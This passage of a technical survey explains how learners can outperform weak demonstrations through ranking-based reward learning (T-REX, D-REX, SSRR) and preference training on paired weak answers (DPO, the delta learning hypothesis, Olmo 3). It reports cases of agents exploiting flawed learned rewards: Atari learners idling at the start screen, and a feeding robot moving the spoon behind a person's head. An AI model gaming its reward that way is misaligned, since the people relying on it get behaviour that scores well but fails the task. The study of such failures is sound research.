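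3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

Comparing noise levels shows which features matter. If falls become more common as noise increases, they are probably bad, and if coins become rarer, they are probably good. A feature that is equally common at every level probably doesn't matter. The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random and that more noise makes it worse, which Brown and colleagues confirmed on average for two walking robots and seven Atari games.

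A systematic error, such as the pilot's late turn, would probably survive this process. Random actions disrupt the error along with the clone's good behavior, so it appears most often in the runs that D-REX ranks highest. A person who ranked real flights could correct the error if at least one flight contained a better turn.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again taking the best of three training runs. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, against 188 for the only demonstration. On Hopper it scored 2,072, against 1,168 for the best demonstration, although an adversarial imitation method reached 2,700. The table shows the results for the games, along with those of a learner that got a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

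| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The last column shows that in three games, a learner that used no information from the demonstrations also beat the best of them, so part of the gain there may come from the games' reward for staying alive. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because a player can survive in them indefinitely without scoring.

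### When is an improvement guaranteed?

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner must beat its demonstrator. Let R* be the true reward, and suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Theorem 1 guarantees an improvement if

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where J measures return under the true reward. The terms are:

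- J(π*) − J(D) is the gap between the best possible policy and the average demonstration. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet.
- ε_Φ measures how far reinforcement learning fell short. It is the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the best policy and the learner's policy.
- ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state at all, including states that no demonstration visited.
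- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task, because an error can recur at every step.

With γ = 0.99, a best possible return of 50, demonstrations that average 20 and ε_Φ = 10, the guarantee holds only if the learned reward is off by less than 0.1 in every state. Nobody can check this without knowing the true reward. A learner can still outperform the demonstrations without meeting this condition.

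The theorem compares the learner only with the average demonstration, but its proof also allows a comparison with the learner's own starting point. The proof shows that the trained learner falls short of the best policy by no more than the right-hand side. A learner that started at 45 would be only 5 below the best, so with ε_Φ at 10 it would have no guarantee of improvement even if the reward were perfect. Guaranteeing improvement for a better starting learner requires both a more accurate reward and more accurate training.

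Rankings help by ruling out wrong rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison eliminates about half of the wrong rewards that remain, so seven comparisons would eliminate over 99%. Real comparisons can eliminate far fewer, because several of them may rule out the same rewards.

### Two rewards for one ranking

All three comparisons in the coin game are redundant in this way. Each step up the ranking adds one coin and removes one fall, so the ranking shows only that a coin is worth more than a fall. "Coins minus falls" fits the ranking, but so does "minus falls", in which coins have no value.

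| Game | Coins | Falls | Coins minus falls | Minus falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst recording | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Middle recording | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Best recording | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled player | 10 | 1 | 9 | −1 |

If the second reward is doubled, its training loss is exactly the same as the first's, so more recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. But the two rewards lead to very different behaviour, because a learner can earn the maximum under "minus falls" by standing still.

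Suppose the true reward is "coins minus falls" and the learner starts as the skilled player in the last row. Training it on "minus falls" would lower its true return from 9 to 0, leaving it worse than the best recording, even though the ranking contained no errors.

Some D-REX learners sat at the start screen and collected small predicted rewards indefinitely. Brown and colleagues solved this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. In the coin game, a recording of standing still would also help, since ranking it below the best recording rules out "minus falls". But ranking it last would rule out the correct reward, because the worst recording has a true return of −2, lower than that of standing still. The only rewards left would be those in which a fall subtracts less than a third of what a coin adds. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be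 the best choice in very risky tasks.

### Accurate predictions and useless policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of failure with much more data. They trained reward networks on 52,326 error-free comparisons for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of noise, including none, so the learner didn't need to go beyond the best demonstration.

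| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well but led to poor policies. They gave the poor policies higher returns than the good ones, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. In the reaching task, for example, the failing policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the successful one.

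In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, so moving the spoon behind the person's head earned more reward than feeding them. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly more common in good states, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Both policies moved into situations that the training data barely covered, just as no recording of the coin game showed a player standing still. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a related case from CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

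The reward network's inputs also matter. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. Errors in the comparisons also made the policies worse, often with little effect on test accuracy.

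Some obvious remedies failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made it worse. The researchers also repeatedly collected ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the earlier ones and retrained. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy remained poor. Increasing the data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3% but hardly helped with the other two tasks. Removing irrelevant inputs in the reaching task helped more, as did giving the network direct information about whether the robot had scratched the itch.

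These findings are compatible with T-REX's successes. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward on HalfCheetah was roughly right once they had 7,140 comparisons. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the network. Rankings seem to work best when the reward is simple and the features that matter are easy to observe. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show whether these conditions hold, so the policy itself needs testing.

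### How much worse is a noisier run?

D-REX is also weak because it records only which run had more noise, not how much more. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) consider three runs whose returns the network could set freely. With the best and worst returns fixed, the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle return is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same three returns as 0%, 50% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none.

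A real network has less freedom because it predicts rewards from states, so two runs through similar states will get similar totals. Still, noise reduces performance differently from task to task. Chen and colleagues measured this decline on ten tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), uses this curve:

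1. Train a first policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's.
2. Run the policy with different amounts of noise and score each run with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores.
4. Train a new reward network to predict each run's value on the curve, then train a policy on that reward.

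They also added noise during the first step to make the rough reward more reliable for noisy runs, and called this variant Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards for each source of noisy runs and each loss.

| Task | Cloned policy, D-REX loss | Cloned policy, SSRR loss | Noisy-AIRL, D-REX loss | Noisy-AIRL, SSRR loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
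| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The new loss made little difference with runs from a cloned policy, as in D-REX. On the hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better runs. The loss made a very large difference only on Ant, and only with runs from Noisy-AIRL. The criticism of D-REX's loss is therefore right in principle, but the quality of the policy that noise is added to can matter more.

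Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored between 2,853 and 3,944 on the three tasks, compared with 1,574 to 2,185 for D-REX. Both methods beat the best demonstrations, which scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For each method, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best of five learned rewards, which nobody could do in a real application.

They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The robot's successful shots travelled 32% faster than the demonstrator's and had more spin. About a quarter of its attempts failed, and the comparison excludes them.

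### Newer tests and longer tasks

Random noise is a crude way to make a policy worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a critical moment, and that noisy runs may not cover all the ways of doing badly. They tested more systematic ways to degrade a policy, and the learned rewards were at least as accurate as before. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not always worsen performance in complex tasks.

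Long contests cause another problem. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) tested D-REX on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between teams of boats. They found that its learned reward was noisy and didn't clearly track which team was winning. They trace this partly to the rule that the better stretch never starts earlier than the worse one. This rule favours rewards that only rise as the game goes on, but a team can end up worse off than it started.

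Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead of short stretches. They discard any pair whose noise ranking contradicts the score, and they train the reward to end above its starting level after a win and below it after a loss. The resulting reward followed the state of the game much more closely, including in games better than those in the training data. But their method used scores that D-REX doesn't need, and they didn't train a policy on the reward, so they haven't yet shown that it produces a better player. The boats they tested on a real river used a cloned policy, which won one game, lost one and drew one.

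Other recent methods need different input from the supervisor. *TROFI* (2025) needs a ranking of only some of the demonstrations. It learns a reward from that ranking with the T-REX loss, then uses the reward to label the rest for offline reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the ranking with a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

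*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers a demonstrator who is competent but constrained, so the robot can do things the person couldn't show it. It describes T-REX, D-REX and SSRR as methods for finding near-optimal actions already present in flawed recordings, where the demonstrator and learner have the same actions available. The evidence supports a broader description. T-REX scored 221 in Breakout when no recording had scored more than 32, and it never saw the demonstrator's actions. Theorem 1 doesn't require the demonstrator and learner to have the same actions, so a more capable robot could in principle use the learned reward to find a better way to do the task.

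## Can a strong model learn from pairs of weak answers?

A language model that copies a weak answer learns its faults along with its merits. A pair of weak answers, one better than the other, also shows how an answer can be improved. T-REX, described in the previous section, used such comparisons to learn a reward for games. Researchers working with language models often skip learning a separate reward and train the model directly on the pairs. In several experiments, this improved models that got worse when they copied the better answer of each pair. In others, it had almost no effect, for reasons that are only partly clear.

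### How direct preference optimization works

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. In one pair from the experiments below, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes to a class where 24 pupils, a teacher and an aide are present. The chosen answer includes all 26 people and gives four cupcakes left over, while the rejected answer omits the two adults and gives six.

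Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. Each answer gets a score:

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely, and β sets how much a given change counts. The loss for a pair is

loss = − log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the chosen answer's lead into a probability. This is the T-REX loss with the model's own probabilities in place of a reward network. At the start both scores are 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the scores to 0.2 and −0.3, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

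In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) divide each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't get extreme scores just for being long.

DPO's loss subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so if two answers of equal length open with the same words, those words add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. SFT on the chosen answer would instead train the model to copy those words, including any mistakes. The drawback of subtracting is that DPO can reduce its loss while making both answers less likely, because scores of −0.3 and −0.8 give the same loss as 0.2 and −0.3.

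### Better and worse answers from weaker models

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from many models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. The best remaining model was rated 1091. The two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, were rated 1103 and 1176. The table shows each student's average score on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills.

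| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT hurt the larger student most, lowering its score for following precise instructions from 78.2 to 59.9, whereas DPO on the same data raised it to 81.1. Some of the damage from SFT may come from the answers' unfamiliar style rather than their weakness, as in the earlier experiments with off-model SFT. The average gains from DPO were small, and they depended on a strong judge, GPT-4, to decide which answer in each pair was better.

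Geng and colleagues propose as a general explanation that the difference in quality between two answers (the quality delta) can be enough to improve a model, even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already produces. They call this the delta learning hypothesis. Imitating the chosen answer would not help, or would do harm, but training the model to prefer it to a worse one can make the model's own answers better than both.

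The researchers first tested this using the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program could count, as the measure of "quality". When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B used 5.9 headings on average. They had the same model write answers with exactly two, three or nine headings, then trained it on those answers.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
| --- | --- |
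| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to copy answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as imitation theory predicts. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81, far more than any training answer had. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO, because the number fell when the preference was reversed and barely changed when both answers had the same number of headings.

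The result also shows that this kind of training can go too far. The trained model put nearly every word in bold, which no reader would want. The pairs contained the information that three headings are better than two, but not the point at which adding more stops helping.

### A model's own answers as the better half

In the next experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the chosen answers itself, so none could exceed its ability, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B wrote the rejected ones. Both models answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. Geng and colleagues then compared three ways of training the larger model, whose average score before this training was 63.9.

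- SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7.
- DPO that preferred its own answers to the smaller model's raised it to 64.3.
- DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2.

The earlier result that a model learns nothing on average from copying itself doesn't apply here, because the model generated its answers by always taking the most probable token. Geng and colleagues suggest that training may have fitted the model to these particular answers at the expense of its broader ability.

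A gain of 0.4 points could be luck, though seven of the eight tests improved. The 1.1-point gap between the two directions of preference is better evidence, because those runs used the same answers and the same algorithm. The labels also needn't be perfect, since the larger model benefited from always preferring its own answers even though the smaller model must have written the better answer to some prompts.

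### Replacing strong supervisors with small models

Tülu 3 is an openly published recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Its preference stage uses about 271,000 prompts, answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and judgements from OpenAI's GPT-4o that cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the eight-billion-parameter student but removed the large models and the judge. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

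The table gives averages over eleven tests. The figures after the model names are parameters in billions.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 over 0.5 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 over 1 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 over 1.5 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. Its 0.4-point lead means little because the researchers followed the Tülu 3 team in reporting the best of five runs with different random seeds.

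The models are called weak because of their average scores, but some score higher than the student on individual tests. Before training, the student scored 31.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1, so the student's rise to 42.6 isn't evidence that it learned from a weaker teacher. The results on school maths problems are better evidence. The student started at 76.0, above the two Llama models' 75.7 and 44.4, and scored 81.5 after training on their pairs. Similarly, the Qwen pairs raised its score for following instructions from 71.3 to 78.6, although the better Qwen model scored only 64.0. On one programming test, however, the student fell from 86.2 to 84.4, even though the better Qwen model scored 90.5.

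Model size was a good guide to quality. When GPT-4o relabelled the best set of pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The size rule needs no judge, which could matter a great deal where human judgement is unreliable. The method also raised the score of a second student, OLMo-2-7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's original preference data gave 54.8.

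Training on the best Qwen pairs made the student less safe, lowering its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger Qwen model, which supplied the "better" answers, was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. On this measure, then, training pushed the student in the wrong direction. That can't be the whole cause, because the Llama pairs also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, and the researchers suspect the prompts that all these datasets share.

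### What decides how much the model gains

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student's score after DPO rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, beyond which a larger gap made little difference. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

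The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly until they were about as good as the student's own. Beyond that point, better ones added little. When they came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was far weaker than the student, the student still improved, but less than the gap alone would predict. SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model improved. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from the three-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion one. The student had already gone through SFT on strong data, so it probably had less to gain from more SFT.

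Two datasets made the student worse than it was before training. One preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to the 32-billion model's, and the other preferred them to the 14-billion model's. During training on these datasets, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, which is the drawback of DPO described above. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour. Large models from one family probably also differ less in quality, so a small delta may have contributed.

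### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in a much simpler kind of learner. A linear classifier, described by a vector θ, labels an input x as 1 if θ · x is positive or zero and as 0 otherwise. The true labels come from a vector θ*. If the inputs are equally spread in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*:

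accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

The cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, therefore measures skill. For each input, the better teacher supplies the chosen label y_c and the worse teacher the rejected label y_r. The student gives label 1 a probability of σ(θ · x), and its loss is − [log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)].

The gradient of log p(y | x) is (y − σ(θ · x))x. Subtracting one label's gradient from the other's removes the student's own prediction and leaves (y_c − y_r)x. Inputs on which the teachers agree therefore teach the student nothing. Averaged over all inputs, each update points along

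v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. The better teacher is closer to the truth by definition, so v has a positive component along θ*, however bad both teachers are. But v also contains the teachers' errors.

A four-dimensional example shows how the two parts work against each other. The truth is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the student is (0.9, 0.436, 0, 0). The teachers are (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0, 0.954), so their difference is (0.3, 0, 0.8, −0.954). The student is right 85.6% of the time, and the teachers 70.5% and 59.7%. The table shows the effect of training that adds a multiple of this difference to the student.

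| Multiple added | Student's vector | Cosine with the truth | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.900, 0.436, 0, 0) | 0.900 | 85.6% |
| 0.05 | (0.915, 0.436, 0.040, −0.048) | 0.901 | 85.7% |
| 0.1 | (0.930, 0.436, 0.080, −0.095) | 0.899 | 85.6% |
| 1 | (1.200, 0.436, 0.800, −0.954) | 0.673 | 73.5% |

A little training on two weaker teachers improves the student, but slightly more leaves it worse than it was before training. The first component grows steadily and turns the student towards the truth, while the third and fourth turn it away. The effect of the third and fourth components depends on their squares, so it is negligible at first and later dominates. In this case the student does best at a multiple of about 0.04 and returns to its starting performance at about 0.08. With unlimited training it would end up at 57.5%, below both teachers.

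The result therefore requires stopping early, and the theorem includes a limit on the length of training. This seems to hold in practice too, since Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from a subset of their Tülu 3 pairs than from all of them.

The theorem also requires that the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's. With α for each classifier's cosine with the truth, and subscript 0 for the student, the condition is

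(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ (e₀ · e_v) > 0

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's vector and of v at right angles to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057. The second term is zero there, because the student errs in the second dimension and the teachers only in the third and fourth.

Suppose the better teacher shares the student's error and is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The second term grows to 0.31, and adding 0.05 times the difference lowers the student's cosine from 0.900 to 0.886. If instead the worse teacher shares the error, as (0.3, 0.954, 0, 0), and the better teacher is unchanged from the table, the same step raises the cosine from 0.900 to 0.920. Rejected answers help most when they contain the student's mistakes and the chosen answers don't.

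Geng and colleagues argue that harmful overlaps are rare in high dimensions, where randomly chosen errors are nearly at right angles. They calculate that at least 90% of random pairs of teachers satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions, when the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time.

However, language models don't make random errors. As described earlier, two models that are both wrong on a multiple-choice question often pick the same wrong answer. The theorem also explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The gain in the example is about a tenth of a percentage point, and adding dimensions wouldn't increase it, while the Tülu student gained six points.

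### Olmo 3 and reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, uses the idea in a complete training recipe. It describes a reasoning model with seven billion parameters that had already been through SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Imitation training seemed to have reached its limit, since more SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse. The developers then paired those answers with ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and ran DPO. The table shows the average over ten tests and three of the individual scores.

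| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after more SFT | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

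SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points, with large gains in mathematics and programming, but it hurt instruction following slightly more than SFT did.

The model that wrote the chosen answers scored almost 13 points above the student, so this isn't a case of learning from weak answers. The developers conjecture that its answers were weaker than those the student had already learned from. Unfamiliar style could also explain the drop, as it may have in the earlier experiments where Qwen models copied stronger teachers. Nobody tested the two explanations against each other. The result does show that a model can learn something useful from the contrast between paired answers even when copying the chosen ones makes it worse.

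Olmo 3's result also helps to interpret the two harmful datasets in the Qwen 2.5 experiment. In both experiments, the chosen answers came from a model much stronger than the student. The rejected answers in the two harmful datasets also came from a much stronger model, while those in Olmo 3's pairs were far worse than the student's own. So strong chosen answers don't seem to cause the harm, but teaching the student to avoid strong rejected answers may cause it.

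DPO also raised the chance that the model solved a competition problem at least once in up to 32 tries, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Its benefit remained after later reinforcement learning. In single runs on the same ten tests, the SFT model averaged 70.1, rising to 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, 72.7 with DPO alone and 74.1 with DPO followed by reinforcement learning.

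### When the training machinery gets in the way

The same kind of data at first made another model worse. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised sub-networks (the "experts") in a layer. They used the preference pairs that the Olmo 3 developers had released for their seven-billion-parameter model. DPO ran to completion, but the model scored lower than it had after SFT. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

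Liu and colleagues traced the problem to load balancing, which adjusts the router so that no expert gets too much of the work. They had tuned it for earlier training stages that used much higher learning rates. DPO changes the weights only slightly, so the router's adjustments could outweigh what the model learned from the pairs. DPO changed the first-choice expert for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, but only 5% with it off. They report that without load balancing, DPO made answers more helpful while preserving the model's reasoning. A poor result after DPO therefore doesn't by itself show that the pairs were bad.

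### Learning a style marker instead of quality

The size rule has a weakness that doesn't depend on the training software. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts which answer was chosen. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this shortcut is.

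Suppose some marker, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and a share p_r of the rejected ones. A program guesses that the answer with the marker is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

taking the absence of the marker as the clue if it is commoner in rejected answers. With p_c = 90% and p_r = 30%, the marker appears only in the chosen answer for 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. It appears only in the rejected answer for 3%, and the remaining 34% are ties. The guess is right 63% + 17% = 80% of the time, without any information about quality.

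Adding prompts doesn't weaken the shortcut, because the two models keep writing in the same ways. The shortcut can also exist when both models use the marker equally often overall. If there are as many mathematics prompts as programming prompts, and the model that writes the chosen answers uses the marker in 90% of mathematics answers and 30% of programming answers while the other model does the reverse, each uses it in 60% of its answers. A student that can tell mathematics from programming can still pick the chosen answer 80% of the time.

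With a varied pool of models, the same marker appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one. If the marker is unrelated to quality, its accuracy in predicting the chosen answer falls to 50%. If better models use it more, for example by writing longer answers, it still partly works as a shortcut.

Curci and colleagues found strong markers distinguishing the two models' answers in real pairs. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of cases. For Gemma 2, the larger model's answer was longer in 87% of cases, compared with 55% in a dataset with many models and a judge. One OLMo 2 pair's answers barely differed in length, but a simple classifier using only eleven formatting features of answers to school maths problems could still tell the two models apart fairly well, and it separated another pair perfectly.

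### Fixed pairs against a judge

In their main experiment, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, which contains answers from many models, judged by a language model. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a fixed pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Before DPO, the student averaged 38.75% on four tests. The table shows how much each dataset changed that average.

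| Source of the pairs | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 32 over 0.6 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4 over 0.6 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32 over 1 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 27 over 9 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7 over 1 | −0.88 |
| Average of the five fixed pairs | −0.14 |

Six other students, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, also did better with the judged data than with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B.

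As a remedy, the researchers drew the answers from nine models without using a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and for each prompt preferred the answer from a higher-tier model to one from a lower-tier model. The next table gives the average change over seven tests, in percentage points.

| Student | Average fixed pair | Nine models, no judge | Many models and a judge |
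| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More variety helped three of the four students but recovered less than half of the judged data's advantage. Much of the improvement was on the instruction-following test, where Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points while losing 3.1 on school maths problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the nine models also differed in ability from those in the fixed pairs.

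It is unclear how much of the failure style markers explain. Curci and colleagues point out that with fixed pairs, students learned to separate chosen from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately, yet improved less on the tests. A shortcut would produce this pattern. The higher accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to suggest one, because a large and consistent difference in quality would also make the answers easier to separate. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly by removing the markers and retraining, which they considered impractical because the markers vary from subject to subject.

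### Why do the results differ so much?

Different tests can't explain the disagreement, because both papers report results for instruction following, truthfulness, school maths and competition maths, although the exact versions differ. Averaged over those four, Tülu's student gained 9.3 points from the best fixed pair and 9.5 from the original data, while OLMo-2-7B gained 6.1 and 7.0. OLMo2-1B lost 0.1 points with the average fixed pair and gained 4.8 from the original data.

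Shortcuts alone can't explain it either. Geng and colleagues also used one fixed pair throughout each dataset, so the formula applies equally to their data. Their students improved even though they had the same opportunity to learn markers.

The choice of pairs probably accounts for some of the gap. Curci and colleagues never tried the Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.2 pairs that had worked best, and three of their five pairs look unpromising for OLMo2-1B. In the Gemma pair, even the model that wrote the rejected answers was far stronger than the student. In both OLMo pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the student. That model solved 67.5% of the school maths problems and the student solved 51.9%, so training taught the student to avoid the answers of a better version of itself. These three pairs gave the only three negative results, a pattern that resembles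 the harm from strong rejected answers in the Qwen 2.5 experiment.

The two Qwen3 pairs have no such obvious fault, yet training on them still gained less than a point. The markers may matter more here. Qwen3-4B usually wrote longer answers than its smaller partner, so a student could learn length instead of quality. In the best Qwen 2.5 data, the rejected answers were longer, averaging 777 tokens against 709 for the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this to small models that sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition would help a student, even if the repetition is only a marker.

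Tuning differed as well. Geng and colleagues tried four dataset sizes in their main experiment and then five random seeds for the best configuration. Curci and colleagues trained every student for 1,000 steps. They found that fixed pairs needed unusually low learning rates, and that higher ones sometimes left the student worse than before DPO. In the linear case, too, a small step along the difference between the teachers improved the student, but a larger one made it worse. Some of their students might therefore have done better with fewer steps, though the researchers searched lower learning rates for the fixed pairs to keep the comparison fair.

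The student's size may matter, since OLMo-2-7B benefited from a fixed pair and OLMo2-1B didn't. But the two experiments used different pairs, so we can't attribute the difference in results to size alone or to the pairs alone. Training both students on both sets of pairs would separate the two effects. *Olmo 3* reports that its developers used both methods for their chat model, adding judged answers from a varied pool of models to the fixed pairs, and that the two kinds of data brought complementary gains.

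## When does a strong student outdo a weak teacher?

In the previous section, the student learned from the contrast between each weak answer and a weaker one. A strong model can sometimes outdo its teacher even when the teacher supplies only one imperfect label per question. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. A student that copied the labels perfectly would also copy their errors, so any gain must come from the student itself.

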